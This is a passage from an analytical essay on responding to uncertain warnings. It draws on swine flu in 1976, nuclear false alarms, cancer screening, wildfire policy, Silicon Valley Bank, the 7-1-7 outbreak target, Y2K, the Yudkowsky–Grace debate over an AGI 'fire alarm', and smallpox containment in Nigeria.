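Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, extended the theory to cases like the second orchard, where doing nothing is the irreversible step. In their example of a polluted lake, the trout may never return once another species has replaced them, even if the water recovers. An authority that controls the pollution and later learns that the lake was safe can allow the pollution again, but it can't recover the cost of the treatment plant. The OECD points out that spending on equipment with only one use is also irreversible, so acting and waiting may both lead to irreversible losses. Option value then depends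 on whether new information would be more useful after acting or after waiting.

Fisher and Hanemann assume that information arrives at the same rate whatever the authority does, but acting often changes that rate. Tracing a patient's contacts slows a disease and also shows how it spreads, which strengthens the case for acting. Killing every animal on a suspect farm, however, may stop an outbreak without anyone learning how dangerous it was.

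### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in which a technology is easiest to change early on, when its harms are hard to foresee. For example, when Britain set up a royal commission on motor cars in the 1900s, one of the main worries was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time a technology's harms are obvious, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

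Waiting for evidence about a technology therefore has a hidden drawback, because the evidence gets harder to act on each year. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended choosing technologies whose faults people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. A government unsure about a new pesticide might license it in one region for five years and keep the older products on sale, so that farmers could switch back if the new one proved harmful.

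Not every technology presents this dilemma. Scientists warned of the harm from lead in petrol in the 1920s, when it had just gone on sale and would have been fairly easy to withdraw, but too few people acted on the warning.

### The 1976 swine flu campaign

In late January 1976, flu broke out at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. About a dozen soldiers fell ill, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and blood tests showed it had infected more than 200 recruits. Investigators found no spread between people anywhere else. On 10 March, advisers to the US Center for Disease Control (CDC) met to decide what to do. According to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), most of the advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but nobody discussed these numbers at the meeting. David Sencer, the CDC's director, then recommended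 vaccinating the whole population, and Congress provided $135 million.

The action threshold gives the plan some support. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's 2013 review for the European Environment Agency, reports that the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination prevented half of such losses, the threshold would be about 4% for a pandemic like 1957's and 7% for one like 1968's. Most of the advisers' range is above both figures.

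But this compares vaccinating everyone with doing nothing, and the government could also have stockpiled the vaccine. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make the government do that instead of using it, but nobody answered. Manufacturers did have to decide within about two weeks whether to make the vaccine, because they needed a new supply of eggs to grow the virus in. Vaccinations could have waited for months, but Sencer's memo presented the two decisions as a single "go or no go" choice.

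Sencer had a serious reason to reject a stockpile. The vaccine took two weeks to work, and flu could spread across a city in that time. In 1957, Americans had received only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks began. Some sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned the campaign and vaccinated people within two months of a second outbreak, which might have been too late for many. Stockpiling would also have saved little money, since it still required buying the vaccine, which accounted for $100 million of the estimated cost. Its main advantage was avoiding needless injections for millions of healthy people.

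Vaccinations began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people. By mid-December, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, and six of the patients had died. The government suspended the campaign on 16 December, and the pandemic never came. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Long Shadow of the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccine ‘Fiasco’* cites the CDC's estimate of about one extra case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

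Even this side effect would not have ruled out the plan in March. Vaccinating 200 million people would have caused about 2,000 extra cases and, if about 6% of patients died as in the early reports, about 110 deaths. The 1968 pandemic killed 33,000 Americans, so even a 2% chance of another like it meant 660 expected deaths. By December, months of surveillance had found no second outbreak, so a pandemic that winter was less likely, though each injection was still as risky as before.

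The worst fault of the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign was that it had no agreed way to change course. In *Reflections*, a chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have made the injections depend on a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) still maintain that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake, but they accept that starting injections on the Fort Dix evidence alone is open to serious question. They also regret President Ford's public role, because a president's own programme is harder to modify or stop.

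The false alarm cost far more than the original budget. Over 4,100 lawsuits followed, and Hansen and Tickner estimate that settlements and legal costs probably matched the $100 million the government had spent directly on the campaign.

### False warnings of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. A training simulation had somehow entered the live warning system. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, and at least ten fighter planes took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. In *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, Forden explains that officers then checked the raw data from satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the check took about six minutes.

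The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir in which President Carter's security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, is told by telephone that 2,200 missiles are coming. A minute before he is due to wake Carter, he hears in another call that the other warning systems show nothing. The memoir puts the calls at three in the morning, but Forden puts the alarm shortly before 9 a.m., so some of the details may be wrong.

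On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames and reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false because an American attack would have used far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system. Ground radar later showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. Petrov's first argument depended on the small number of missiles reported, and Forden thinks that if the sunlight had looked like hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its own missiles.

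The harm done by a launch depends heavily on whether the alarm is real, so the rule needs a slightly different form. Let H be the harm of launching in response to a false alarm, and B the benefit of launching before real missiles land. Launching makes sense only if the probability p that the alarm is real satisfies pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H/(H + B). If starting a nuclear war by mistake is 100 times as bad as losing the chance to launch before missiles land, the threshold is about 99%.

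Military planners wanted to be able to launch quickly because an attack could destroy missiles in their silos, and because they hoped the prospect of quick retaliation would deter an attack. But launching early would do little to protect cities already under attack. Submarines that can survive an attack and retaliate later reduce the benefit of launching early even further, and they give leaders time to find out whether a warning is real.

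Putting forces on alert is easier to reverse than a launch, but it is dangerous if the other side notices. After the American false alarms, a US defence official would not rule out that Soviet officers might detect an American alert and start their own. When a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm in June 1980, the Americans started the bombers' engines but did not send up fighters.

### Cancer screening and overdiagnosis

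*Overdiagnosis* means finding a disease that would never have caused symptoms or death. The test is accurate, but the diagnosis is a false alarm in the sense used here, because the disease would not have become serious. Some tumours grow too slowly to cause harm, and a few disappear by themselves, much as some outbreaks die out by chance.

Schilling and colleagues reported in 2002 on a German trial that tested nearly 1.5 million one-year-olds for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. Screening found 149 cases. About 1.3 per 100,000 screened children died of the disease, compared with 1.2 per 100,000 in areas without screening. The researchers estimated that screening led to about seven needless diagnoses per 100,000 children. Some of these children had surgery or chemotherapy for tumours that would have gone away without treatment. The dangerous tumours mostly appeared later or grew too fast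 for a single test to help.

Screening for prostate cancer saves lives but can also cause harm. The European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer followed about 162,000 men for 23 years. Men invited for screening were 13% less likely to die of the disease. For every 456 men invited, screening prevented one death and led to about 12 extra diagnoses. Most of the extra cancers would probably never have caused trouble. If every diagnosis led to surgery or radiotherapy, many men would risk incontinence or impotence for each life saved.

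Doctors can reduce the harm from unnecessary treatment by treating fewer of the cancers they find. In Britain's ProtecT trial, 1,643 men with early prostate cancer were randomly assigned to surgery, radiotherapy or regular monitoring. After 15 years, about 3% had died of prostate cancer, with no clear difference between the groups. But the cancer had spread in 9% of the monitored men, compared with 5% in each of the other groups. About three-fifths of the monitored men eventually had surgery or radiotherapy, while the rest avoided both for 15 years. Monitoring lets people respond to a weak warning without immediately taking drastic action.

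### Wildfires

In 1935 the US Forest Service set a goal of controlling every fire by 10 a.m. on the day after it was reported. This early-response policy made later fires worse in many dry forests, where frequent small fires had previously cleared dead wood and young trees. Without those small fires, the fuel built up until some fires became too intense to stop.

Suppression also changes which fires spread. Crews can usually put out a fire in cool, damp weather, so most of the land that burns does so in hot, dry, windy conditions. Kreider and colleagues simulated this bias in a 2024 study, *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change and fuel accumulation*. Over a human lifetime, the bias affected the modelled fires more than either fuel build-up or climate change did alone.

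The action threshold still works here if the cost of acting includes damage from future fires. If putting out a small fire prevents $1 million of damage but adds $3 million to the expected cost of later fires, letting the fire burn within limits is better. Near a town in August, the immediate danger may be large enough to justify putting it out. The argument about fuel is also much weaker in forests that naturally burn only once a century or less often.

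Managers can remove the fuel deliberately. In a 2024 review of studies from the western United States, Davis and colleagues found that thinning a forest and then doing a controlled burn made later wildfires about 62% to 72% less severe. Controlled burns very rarely escape, but two did in New Mexico in 2022. They merged into the largest wildfire in the state's history, which burned about 138,000 hectares.

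Most outbreaks do not resemble dry forests in this way. Stopping one Ebola outbreak does not make the next one deadlier. It does leave people without the immunity that infection would have given them, but letting the virus spread would kill many people. Applying the lesson of wildfires elsewhere would require evidence that small events reduce the danger of large ones.

### How often regulators overreact

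Opponents of precaution often say it leads governments to regulate harmless things. Hansen and Tickner tested this by searching the literature and interviewing experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had imposed measures against the suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the risk did not exist.

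| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| No government regulated it | 11 |
| The critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 |
| The measure traded one risk for another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four genuine false alarms were swine flu, the cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, American limits on irradiated food, and the extra maize planted in 1971 to guard against a crop disease that turned out to be mild that year.

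Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that an earlier version of the review labelled many uncertain risks as real. That version was Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox argues, for example, that the reviewers sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause.

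Even if all 28 "real" verdicts are right, the 32 unsettled cases leave a wide range for the number of false alarms. If all of them turned out to be harmless and regulated, that number would rise from four to 36, or 41% of the list. Some of these cases are becoming clearer. Hansen and Tickner listed brain cancer from mobile phones as unsettled, but a review for WHO concluded in 2024 that phones probably do not cause it.

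Neither figure measures how often precaution goes wrong, because the list contains only cases that critics chose to write about. It leaves out needless rules that nobody noticed and sensible rules that nobody attacked. It also excludes harm from alarms that never led to regulation, such as the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which led many British parents to refuse the vaccine.

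The review shows that many of the critics' favourite examples of false alarms are poor ones, including acid rain and the destruction of the ozone layer. Hansen and Tickner's claim that governments can quickly catch overreactions is less convincing. Governments recognised the swine flu mistake within a year, but the saccharin warning lasted 23 years, until 2000, and American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation for most of two decades.

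### Responses for weak evidence

When evidence is weak, the best responses usually take little money or effort, are easy to reverse and provide information. Weaker evidence is enough to justify a response that takes little money or effort. Being able to reverse it limits the damage from a false alarm, and the information helps officials decide whether to go further. Retesting a sample meets all three criteria, as does asking a patient's contacts to stay at home for a few days while a laboratory tests them.

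The cost and reversibility of a response, and the value of waiting for a test, can be misjudged. A market closure that costs £1 million is cheap once but becomes expensive if it happens every week. A temporary rule can stay in place because nobody removes it, so it should expire unless officials renew it. A test is worth waiting for only if its result could change the decision and will arrive while a response can still work.

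When no mild response is good enough, officials may have to take an expensive and irreversible step on weak evidence, because the likely loss is enormous and the chance to intervene will pass before they learn more. Such a step can meet the action threshold even when the probability of catastrophe is 1%, but officials need to scrutinize their estimate of the harm from the response as closely as their estimate of the harm from the threat.

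Officials can often divide a drastic response into steps and agree beforehand what evidence would justify each one. In 1976 the U.S. government could have ordered the swine flu vaccine in March, shipped it to the states over the summer and prepared the clinics. It could also have announced how large a second outbreak would have to be before vaccinations began, and when it would put the vaccine into storage if no outbreak came.

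## Why warnings go unheeded

People sometimes ignore a danger in plain sight, even when reporting it would take only a minute. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while white smoke poured into the room through a vent. The researchers watched through a one-way mirror for up to six minutes to see whether anyone would report it.

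| Who was in the room | Number of trials | Trials in which a student reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 | 75% |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 10% |
| Three students | 8 | 38% |

If each of three students had independently had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would have done so in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). But in five of the eight groups nobody reported it, even when it made them cough. Most of those who didn't report the smoke said they had decided it was something harmless, such as steam. They may have been afraid of looking panicky, or they may have taken the others' calm as evidence that nothing was wrong.

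In a companion experiment, Darley and Latané had students sit in separate rooms and listen over an intercom as another student seemed to have a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only witness, 85% reported it before the victim's voice was cut off, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. The students could not see anyone else looking calm, so the likely reason for the lower rate is that each assumed someone else would act.

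Watching other people stay calm seems to be more dangerous than sharing responsibility with them. If five witnesses each have a 31% chance of acting, at least one will report the emergency about 84% of the time, so the victim is hardly worse off than with a single witness. In the smoke-filled room, however, three people together did much worse than one person alone.

The experiment had only eight groups of three, so the 38% is very imprecise, but the general effect is well established. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined studies of more than 7,700 people and found that individuals help less when others are present, although the effect is weaker in clearly dangerous emergencies. Street conflicts are much less ambiguous than smoke from a vent, and when Philpot and colleagues (2020) examined security footage of 219 of them in Britain, the Netherlands and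 South Africa, they found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. Intervention was more likely when more bystanders were present.

The smoke-filled room experiment suggests only that a group of strangers may underreact to an ambiguous danger for several minutes. It cannot show that a government or an industry will underreact for years, because their members have time to investigate the danger, argue about it and assign someone to deal with it.

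### The fire-alarm debate

In 2017 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the experiment to argue against waiting for a clear sign of approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. He pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door. But people leave when the alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for going outside.

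Yudkowsky argued that no such alarm will ring for AGI, because people can always dispute what an advance in AI means. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude that chess needed less intelligence than they had thought. They might dispute even an AI warning shot in this way. Anyone who waits for an undisputed sign will therefore act too late to help much.

Yudkowsky also argued that big advances look distant until just before they happen, even to the people responsible for them. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. These examples show that experts can be badly surprised, but Yudkowsky chose them for that reason, so they are weak evidence of how often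 it happens.

Yudkowsky suggests a test for people who feel too uncertain to act. They can imagine that everyone shares their estimate of the danger and agrees on the right precaution. If acting would then feel easy, something other than uncertainty about the danger was holding them back.

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but doubts that fire alarms remove that fear. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed put even though an alarm rang as well. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, then readily obeyed a person in a vest. *The effects of three environmental factors on building evacuation time* mentions a similar delay during a fire in a New York apartment building, where residents did not react immediately to the alarm because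 of earlier false alarms or drills.

Grace thinks that concern usually builds gradually. When there may be a fire, one person mentions a smell, another agrees that it might be smoke, and someone gets up to look. She gives the ozone layer as an example. A few worried scientists investigated, the US National Academy of Sciences supported them in 1976, and bans on some uses of CFCs followed, without any single event that convinced everyone.

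Grace adds in *Beyond fire alarms* that real fire alarms work partly because someone planned for them. A university can require everyone to leave when the bell rings, and whoever wrote that rule months earlier did not look frightened for doing so. One reader's comment on the essay replies that this supports Yudkowsky's concern, because such mechanisms take considerable resources to set up and so nobody has built one for most dangers.

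The disagreement matters most when time is short. The gradual process Grace describes took 13 years for the ozone layer, from the first published warning about CFCs in 1974 to the Montreal Protocol in 1987. That was soon enough because the problem developed slowly. For an epidemic that doubles every few days, somebody has to decide beforehand what will count as an alarm and how people must respond. Nobody knows how much time there would be to respond to advanced AI, which is a good reason to build alarms for it without assuming that gradual concern is useless.

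### Four ways a warning can fail

People who notice a problem in an institution can rarely stop it themselves, so they have to warn someone who can. That warning can fail in at least four ways, and each needs a different remedy.

A warning may never reach a decision-maker. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard about the objection.

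Decision-makers may hear a warning and not believe it. In May 2011, a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri. Sirens had sounded 17 minutes before it touched down, but many residents waited for confirmation before taking shelter. Their doubt was understandable, because about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms.

Sometimes everyone believes a warning, but no one is responsible for acting on it. Institutions can then behave like the bystanders in the seizure experiment. Two agencies may each assume that the other is investigating, or a committee may discuss the danger at every meeting without assigning anyone to fix it.

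Finally, people who believe a warning and have the authority to act may still hold back because they fear the consequences of acting, as the British government did for a time in March 2020. WHO learned of the West African Ebola epidemic in March 2014 but did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, after more than 900 deaths. AP later published internal emails showing that senior officials had considered a declaration in June but worried about angering the affected countries and hurting their economies.

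It can be hard to tell from outside whether officials fail to act on a warning because they doubt it or because they don't want to pay for a response. Officials who don't want to pay have a reason to doubt the warning, and may ask for more evidence when the real obstacle is the cost. One way to find out is to ask them what evidence would be enough. If they cannot say, more evidence will probably not help.

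### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank held deposits for technology companies. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, to $211 billion, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Rates began to rise in March 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervised SVB. In April 2023 it published a review of its own work, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. According to the review, examiners had found many of the bank's weaknesses well before the run.

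| Date | What the supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six findings about how SVB would obtain cash in a crisis |
| May 2022 | Issued three findings about its board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Lowered its rating for governance and began drafting an agreement to make it improve |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding about its exposure to interest rates |
| March 2023 | Had 31 findings still open and the agreement unfinished when SVB failed |

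The warnings reached people who could act. SVB's managers received the findings, and Barr testified that staff had told the Federal Reserve's governors about the bank's risks in mid-February 2023. But the supervisors underestimated the danger. In their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, they noticed weaknesses in how SVB handled interest-rate risk, yet they issued no formal finding about them until November 2022.

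Responsibility for supervising SVB was also unclear. A new supervisory team took over in 2021 because the bank had grown so large. The review found that decisions depended too much on consensus, and that supervisors kept gathering evidence after they had enough to demand changes. Some staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before acting.

SVB's managers had a reason to wait, because protection against rising rates would have reduced short-term profits. They even removed some of the protection they had. Waiting made the problem far more expensive to fix. At the end of 2021, the bonds that SVB planned to hold until they matured were worth roughly $1 billion less than their value in its accounts. A year later the gap was about $15 billion, and selling the bonds would have wiped out nearly all of the bank's $16 billion in equity.

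The Federal Reserve was reviewing its own conduct, and some of its conclusions are disputed. Barr partly blamed looser rules and less assertive supervision after 2018, but his predecessor, Randal Quarles, rejected that explanation. The dispute does not affect the dates in the table, which show that 16 months passed between the first serious findings and the collapse, during which supervisors mostly issued more findings.

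### The 7-1-7 target

Health agencies can measure how long each stage of detecting and responding to an outbreak takes. Resolve to Save Lives, a nonprofit, proposed the *7-1-7 target*, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, one day to notify the public health authorities, and another seven to complete the early response, including steps such as confirming the disease in a laboratory, tracing contacts and telling the public how to stay safe.

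The 7-1-7 Alliance's *From 18 countries to yours* (2025) applies the target to 148 outbreaks in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Americas.

| Stage | Time allowed | Outbreaks that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days from emergence | 62% |
| Notification | 1 day from detection | 75% |
| Early response | 7 days from notification | 47% |
| All three | 15 days | 28% |

If success at each stage were independent, 22% of outbreaks would have met all three deadlines. The actual figure is a little higher, probably because outbreaks in some countries, or of some diseases, are more likely to meet each deadline. Response is the weakest stage, so even perfect detection and notification would have raised the overall figure to at most 47%.

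The reasons for delay partly match the four failures. In 28% of outbreaks, health workers did not suspect the disease, so nobody recognised the warning. Responders lacked resources in 30%, and laboratory confirmation was a problem in 27%. These obstacles also worsen one another. If a team has no fuel to collect samples, the laboratory cannot confirm the disease, and officials may then refuse to release vaccines.

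Countries can be slow to respond to an outbreak even when a vaccine exists. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* (2026) reports that countries met the response deadline in 39% of 109 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases, compared with 60% of 484 other outbreaks. Routine immunisation programmes often manage vaccine-preventable outbreaks separately from the emergency teams, and the Alliance blames the delays on poor coordination and slow funding. It cites Burnet Institute modelling, which suggests that starting vaccination by day 15, earlier than the current average, would prevent about 80% of cases in a cholera outbreak.

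Five studies supported by the 7-1-7 Alliance cover Cambodia, Liberia, South Sudan, Thailand and Zambia. The Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) gives a total of 1,680 outbreaks, although the country figures add up to 1,660. Thailand accounts for 1,415 outbreaks, so a combined average would mostly describe Thailand.

Differences within countries are more informative. In Thailand, authorities met the response deadline in 99% of outbreaks of dangerous communicable diseases, but they did not meet the full target in any hotel outbreak. Hotel owners may fear losing guests if they report illness, though poor coordination between agencies could also explain the missed targets. Zambia met the full target in 60% of its cholera outbreaks, compared with 33% for mpox and unfamiliar hazards, which suggests that its long experience with cholera helps.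 In four of the five countries, patients were slow to seek care, and faster action by officials cannot fix that delay.

The 7-1-7 Alliance promotes the target that it evaluates, and its finding that countries benefit from adopting 7-1-7 needs a comparison with countries that did not adopt it. According to its *7-1-7 Global Data Dashboard*, more than 30 countries contribute data voluntarily, so governments with embarrassing records may stay out. The data also omit outbreaks that nobody detected. The true share of outbreaks that meet the target could therefore be well below 28%. The finding that response is the weakest stage may be less reliable than it looks, since undetected outbreaks would count as failures of detection.

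The target also measures speed, which is only a means to containment. Responders contained the 2025 Ebola outbreak in Bulape even though detection and notification together took at least 12 days, and the target allows eight.

### Y2K and the credit for prevention

People who act on a warning may get little credit for it. In the 1990s many computers stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing this "Y2K" problem. On 1 January 2000 almost nothing serious went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had never been real.

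The economist John Quiggin has argued that much of the spending on the Y2K bug was unnecessary. Countries such as Italy prepared far less than the United States or Britain, as did many small businesses and schools, yet they had few problems. On this view, fixing most systems after they failed would have been cheaper.

Programmers who worked on the repairs reply that they found and fixed real faults. A few they missed caused harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the error until May 2000. Countries that prepared little also benefited from the work of others, because software companies had corrected products they sold worldwide.

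Both sides are probably right about different systems. Repairing bank and power station software beforehand was sensible, because failure could have been disastrous and hard to reverse. Waiting would have been fine for an office computer that might print the wrong date on a letter. The smooth New Year doesn't show how much of the total was worth spending, because we would expect the same result whether the repairs worked or were unnecessary.

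A period without disasters is weak evidence that a prevention programme works. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening each year, and a prevention programme would cut this to 1% if it works. A year without a disaster is 99% likely if the programme works and 90% likely if it does nothing. Each such year therefore multiplies the odds that the programme works by only 1.1. It would take about 24 of them in a row to multiply the odds by ten, which is longer than a finance minister looking for savings is likely to wait.

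Elections make the problem worse by giving officials who want credit a reason to wait until the harm is visible. In 2009, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra reported that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparation, even though each dollar of preparation saved an estimated $15 in later damage.

One solution is to judge prevention by evidence that appears before the disaster would. Y2K teams could set a computer's clock forward and see whether the computer failed. Health agencies can record how many imported cases their tracers caught, and banking supervisors can record how many weaknesses banks fixed.

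### Responsibility, deadlines and protected reporting

Giving one named person the job of responding to a warning should help when everyone assumes that somebody else will act. In the five-country studies, every country that had made meaningful progress with 7-1-7 had a dedicated government champion and a coordination team. That is weak evidence, because countries that made little progress may have had champions too. The person also needs authority and money. A district health officer who must wait a week for permission to hire a truck cannot meet a seven-day deadline, so the Alliance recommends keeping emergency funds at district level.

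Deadlines make delays visible while there is still time to correct them. They need to apply to supervisors as well as to the people doing the work. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors could have set a deadline for the bank to fix its most serious problems, with an automatic penalty for missing it. Without a deadline, they spent seven months drafting an agreement that nobody signed.

Protecting people who report problems helps warnings reach decision-makers. In the United States, pilots who break a rule can report it confidentially to NASA within ten days and usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the violation was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident. In exchange for waiving some penalties, regulators learn about dangers that pilots might otherwise hide. Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, had no such protection when he warned colleagues about a new disease that resembled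 SARS, and police reprimanded him in January 2020.

Protecting people who report problems will also bring in more mistaken reports. An agency that invites reports needs staff to sort them, or the important ones may go unread. And protection doesn't help when leaders have already heard a warning but would prefer not to pay to act on it.

### How triggers work and how they fail

A trigger is most useful when acting would cause losses or embarrassment. Officials agree to it while the danger is still hypothetical, when caution doesn't look like panic and nobody knows who will bear the losses. Once the trigger is met, they only have to follow the plan, as British officials did with the livestock ban in 2007, and anyone who wants to delay has to argue for an exception.

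A vague trigger, such as "if the situation deteriorates significantly", leaves officials to debate during the emergency what counts as significant, which is the debate the trigger was supposed to prevent. WHO's criteria for an international emergency include an "extraordinary event", a term vague enough to let its officials hesitate in 2014. A trigger such as two confirmed cases with no known link would be better, because a laboratory and a tracing team can establish that without a debate.

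A precisely defined trigger can still be renegotiated once it is reached. Countries that use the euro agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of national income or face a procedure that could end in fines. In November 2003, when France and Germany had both exceeded the limit, finance ministers voted to suspend the procedure against them. The trigger had worked as written, but the two governments were powerful enough to set it aside. Officials would find it harder to override a plan quietly if the plan were public and they had to publish their reasons.

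People can also game a trigger by changing the measurement. When SVB exceeded one of its own limits on interest-rate risk in 2022, its managers changed their model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits at the bank, which lowered the measured risk without changing the bonds. The 7-1-7 target has a similar weakness, since a health ministry could improve its detection score by choosing a later date for an outbreak's start. For this reason, the organization that does the measuring should not also be the one that pays for the response.

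A trigger can also track the wrong quantity without anyone cheating. Since 1991, US law has required regulators to intervene when a bank's capital falls below certain levels. SVB's official capital stayed above those levels almost until the bank failed, because accounting and capital rules let it leave out most of the losses on its bonds. Supervisors therefore had to rely on their own judgement, which caused delays. A second trigger based on the market value of the bonds might have forced them to act in 2022.

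A general trigger for action can work even for a danger nobody has imagined, if it depends on the harm and not on the cause. For example, a health ministry could agree to send an investigation team within a day whenever two health workers at the same clinic die of an unexplained illness. The ministry would not need to know which virus to look for before sending the team, though the team would often find something ordinary.

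## Containing a problem quickly

A team that reaches an outbreak early still has to stop it from growing. William Foege, an American doctor who helped eradicate smallpox, first learned how to do that with forest fires. *House on Fire* (Foege, 2011) describes his two summers with the US Forest Service, when crews rarely had water. The crews cleared a strip of ground down to bare soil, and the fire stopped there because it had nothing to burn.

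Clearing a strip all the way around a fire contains it, even though it is still burning inside. If the wind drops and the fire spreads half as fast, it is not yet contained. Putting out the last embers removes the source, and replanting the trees is recovery.

### Holding R below one

Containing an epidemic means keeping the reproduction number R, the average number of people each case infects, below 1. If there are 100 cases and R is 3, the fifth round of infection will have 24,300 new cases. Measures that cut R to 1.5 reduce this to about 760, but the outbreak is still growing. If R is 0.9, the fifth round has 59 new cases, and if R is 0.5, it has three.

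Isolating patients lowers R. Let R₀ be its value without isolation, f the share of cases that health workers isolate, and θ the share of a patient's transmission that happens before isolation. Then

R = R₀ × [1 − f(1 − θ)]

and containment requires

f > (1 − 1/R₀)/(1 − θ)

The table shows the share of cases that health workers would have to isolate.

| R₀ | No early transmission | 20% early | 40% early |
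|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 63% | 83% |
| 3 | 67% | 83% | Impossible |
| 6 | 83% | Impossible | Impossible |

Even isolating every patient on the first day of illness cannot contain an outbreak if the share of transmission that occurs before symptoms, θ, is at least 1/R₀. Health workers then have to trace contacts to find infected people before they fall ill, or reduce contact across the whole population.

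Lane (2006) reports in *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox* that a smallpox patient rarely infected as many as three other people and was not infectious for the first few days of fever. Isolating about two-thirds of patients during those days would therefore have been enough to contain the disease. Measles patients in West Africa, by contrast, often infected six or more people.

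Two measures can stop an outbreak together even if neither would alone. If health workers isolate half of all cases before they infect anyone, R falls from 3 to 1.5. If they also vaccinate, in time, half of the people the remaining patients would have infected, R falls to 0.75.

### Smallpox in eastern Nigeria

In 1966 Foege was a medical missionary in eastern Nigeria and a consultant to the CDC, which was about to help 19 African countries vaccinate their entire populations against smallpox. Few of the campaign's supplies had arrived when another missionary radioed him on 4 December about a possible case.

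In *Dr. William Foege* (2006), an oral history, Foege describes responding to a smallpox outbreak with little vaccine. The local missionaries talked by radio every evening at seven, so he gave each of them part of the map and asked them to send runners to every village in it. A day later he knew where the smallpox was. He used most of the vaccine in those villages. He used the rest in three areas where infected people were likely to go next, based on markets and family ties, and the virus was already incubating in two of them.

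*Western and Central Africa*, a chapter of WHO's history of smallpox eradication, records that this outbreak ended in four weeks, after 19 cases. Two nearby outbreaks, of 14 and five cases, ended within three weeks.

Mass vaccination was less reliable than Foege had expected. In the town of Abakaliki, teams vaccinated 93% of the population according to Foege, or 88% according to Lane. Smallpox broke out there soon afterwards and infected 33 people. Foege says all the cases were in a church whose members had refused vaccination. High average coverage does little to protect unvaccinated people who spend much of their time together.

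The regional health ministry agreed to concentrate on finding and containing outbreaks. By the end of June 1967, the month before civil war began, the Eastern Region appeared to be free of smallpox. The teams had vaccinated only about 750,000 of its 12 million people, or 6%. That figure excludes people who were already immune from earlier campaigns. It includes mass vaccination in towns where smallpox was present, so the teams had not relied only on vaccinating contacts.

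In June 1968 Foege proposed the same priority for all the countries where smallpox remained. He wanted to start in September and October, when there were few cases to contain. Reported cases rose from 197 in August to 289 in September because the teams were searching harder, and then fell steadily. The last known case in western and central Africa was in May 1970, more than 18 months before the target date.

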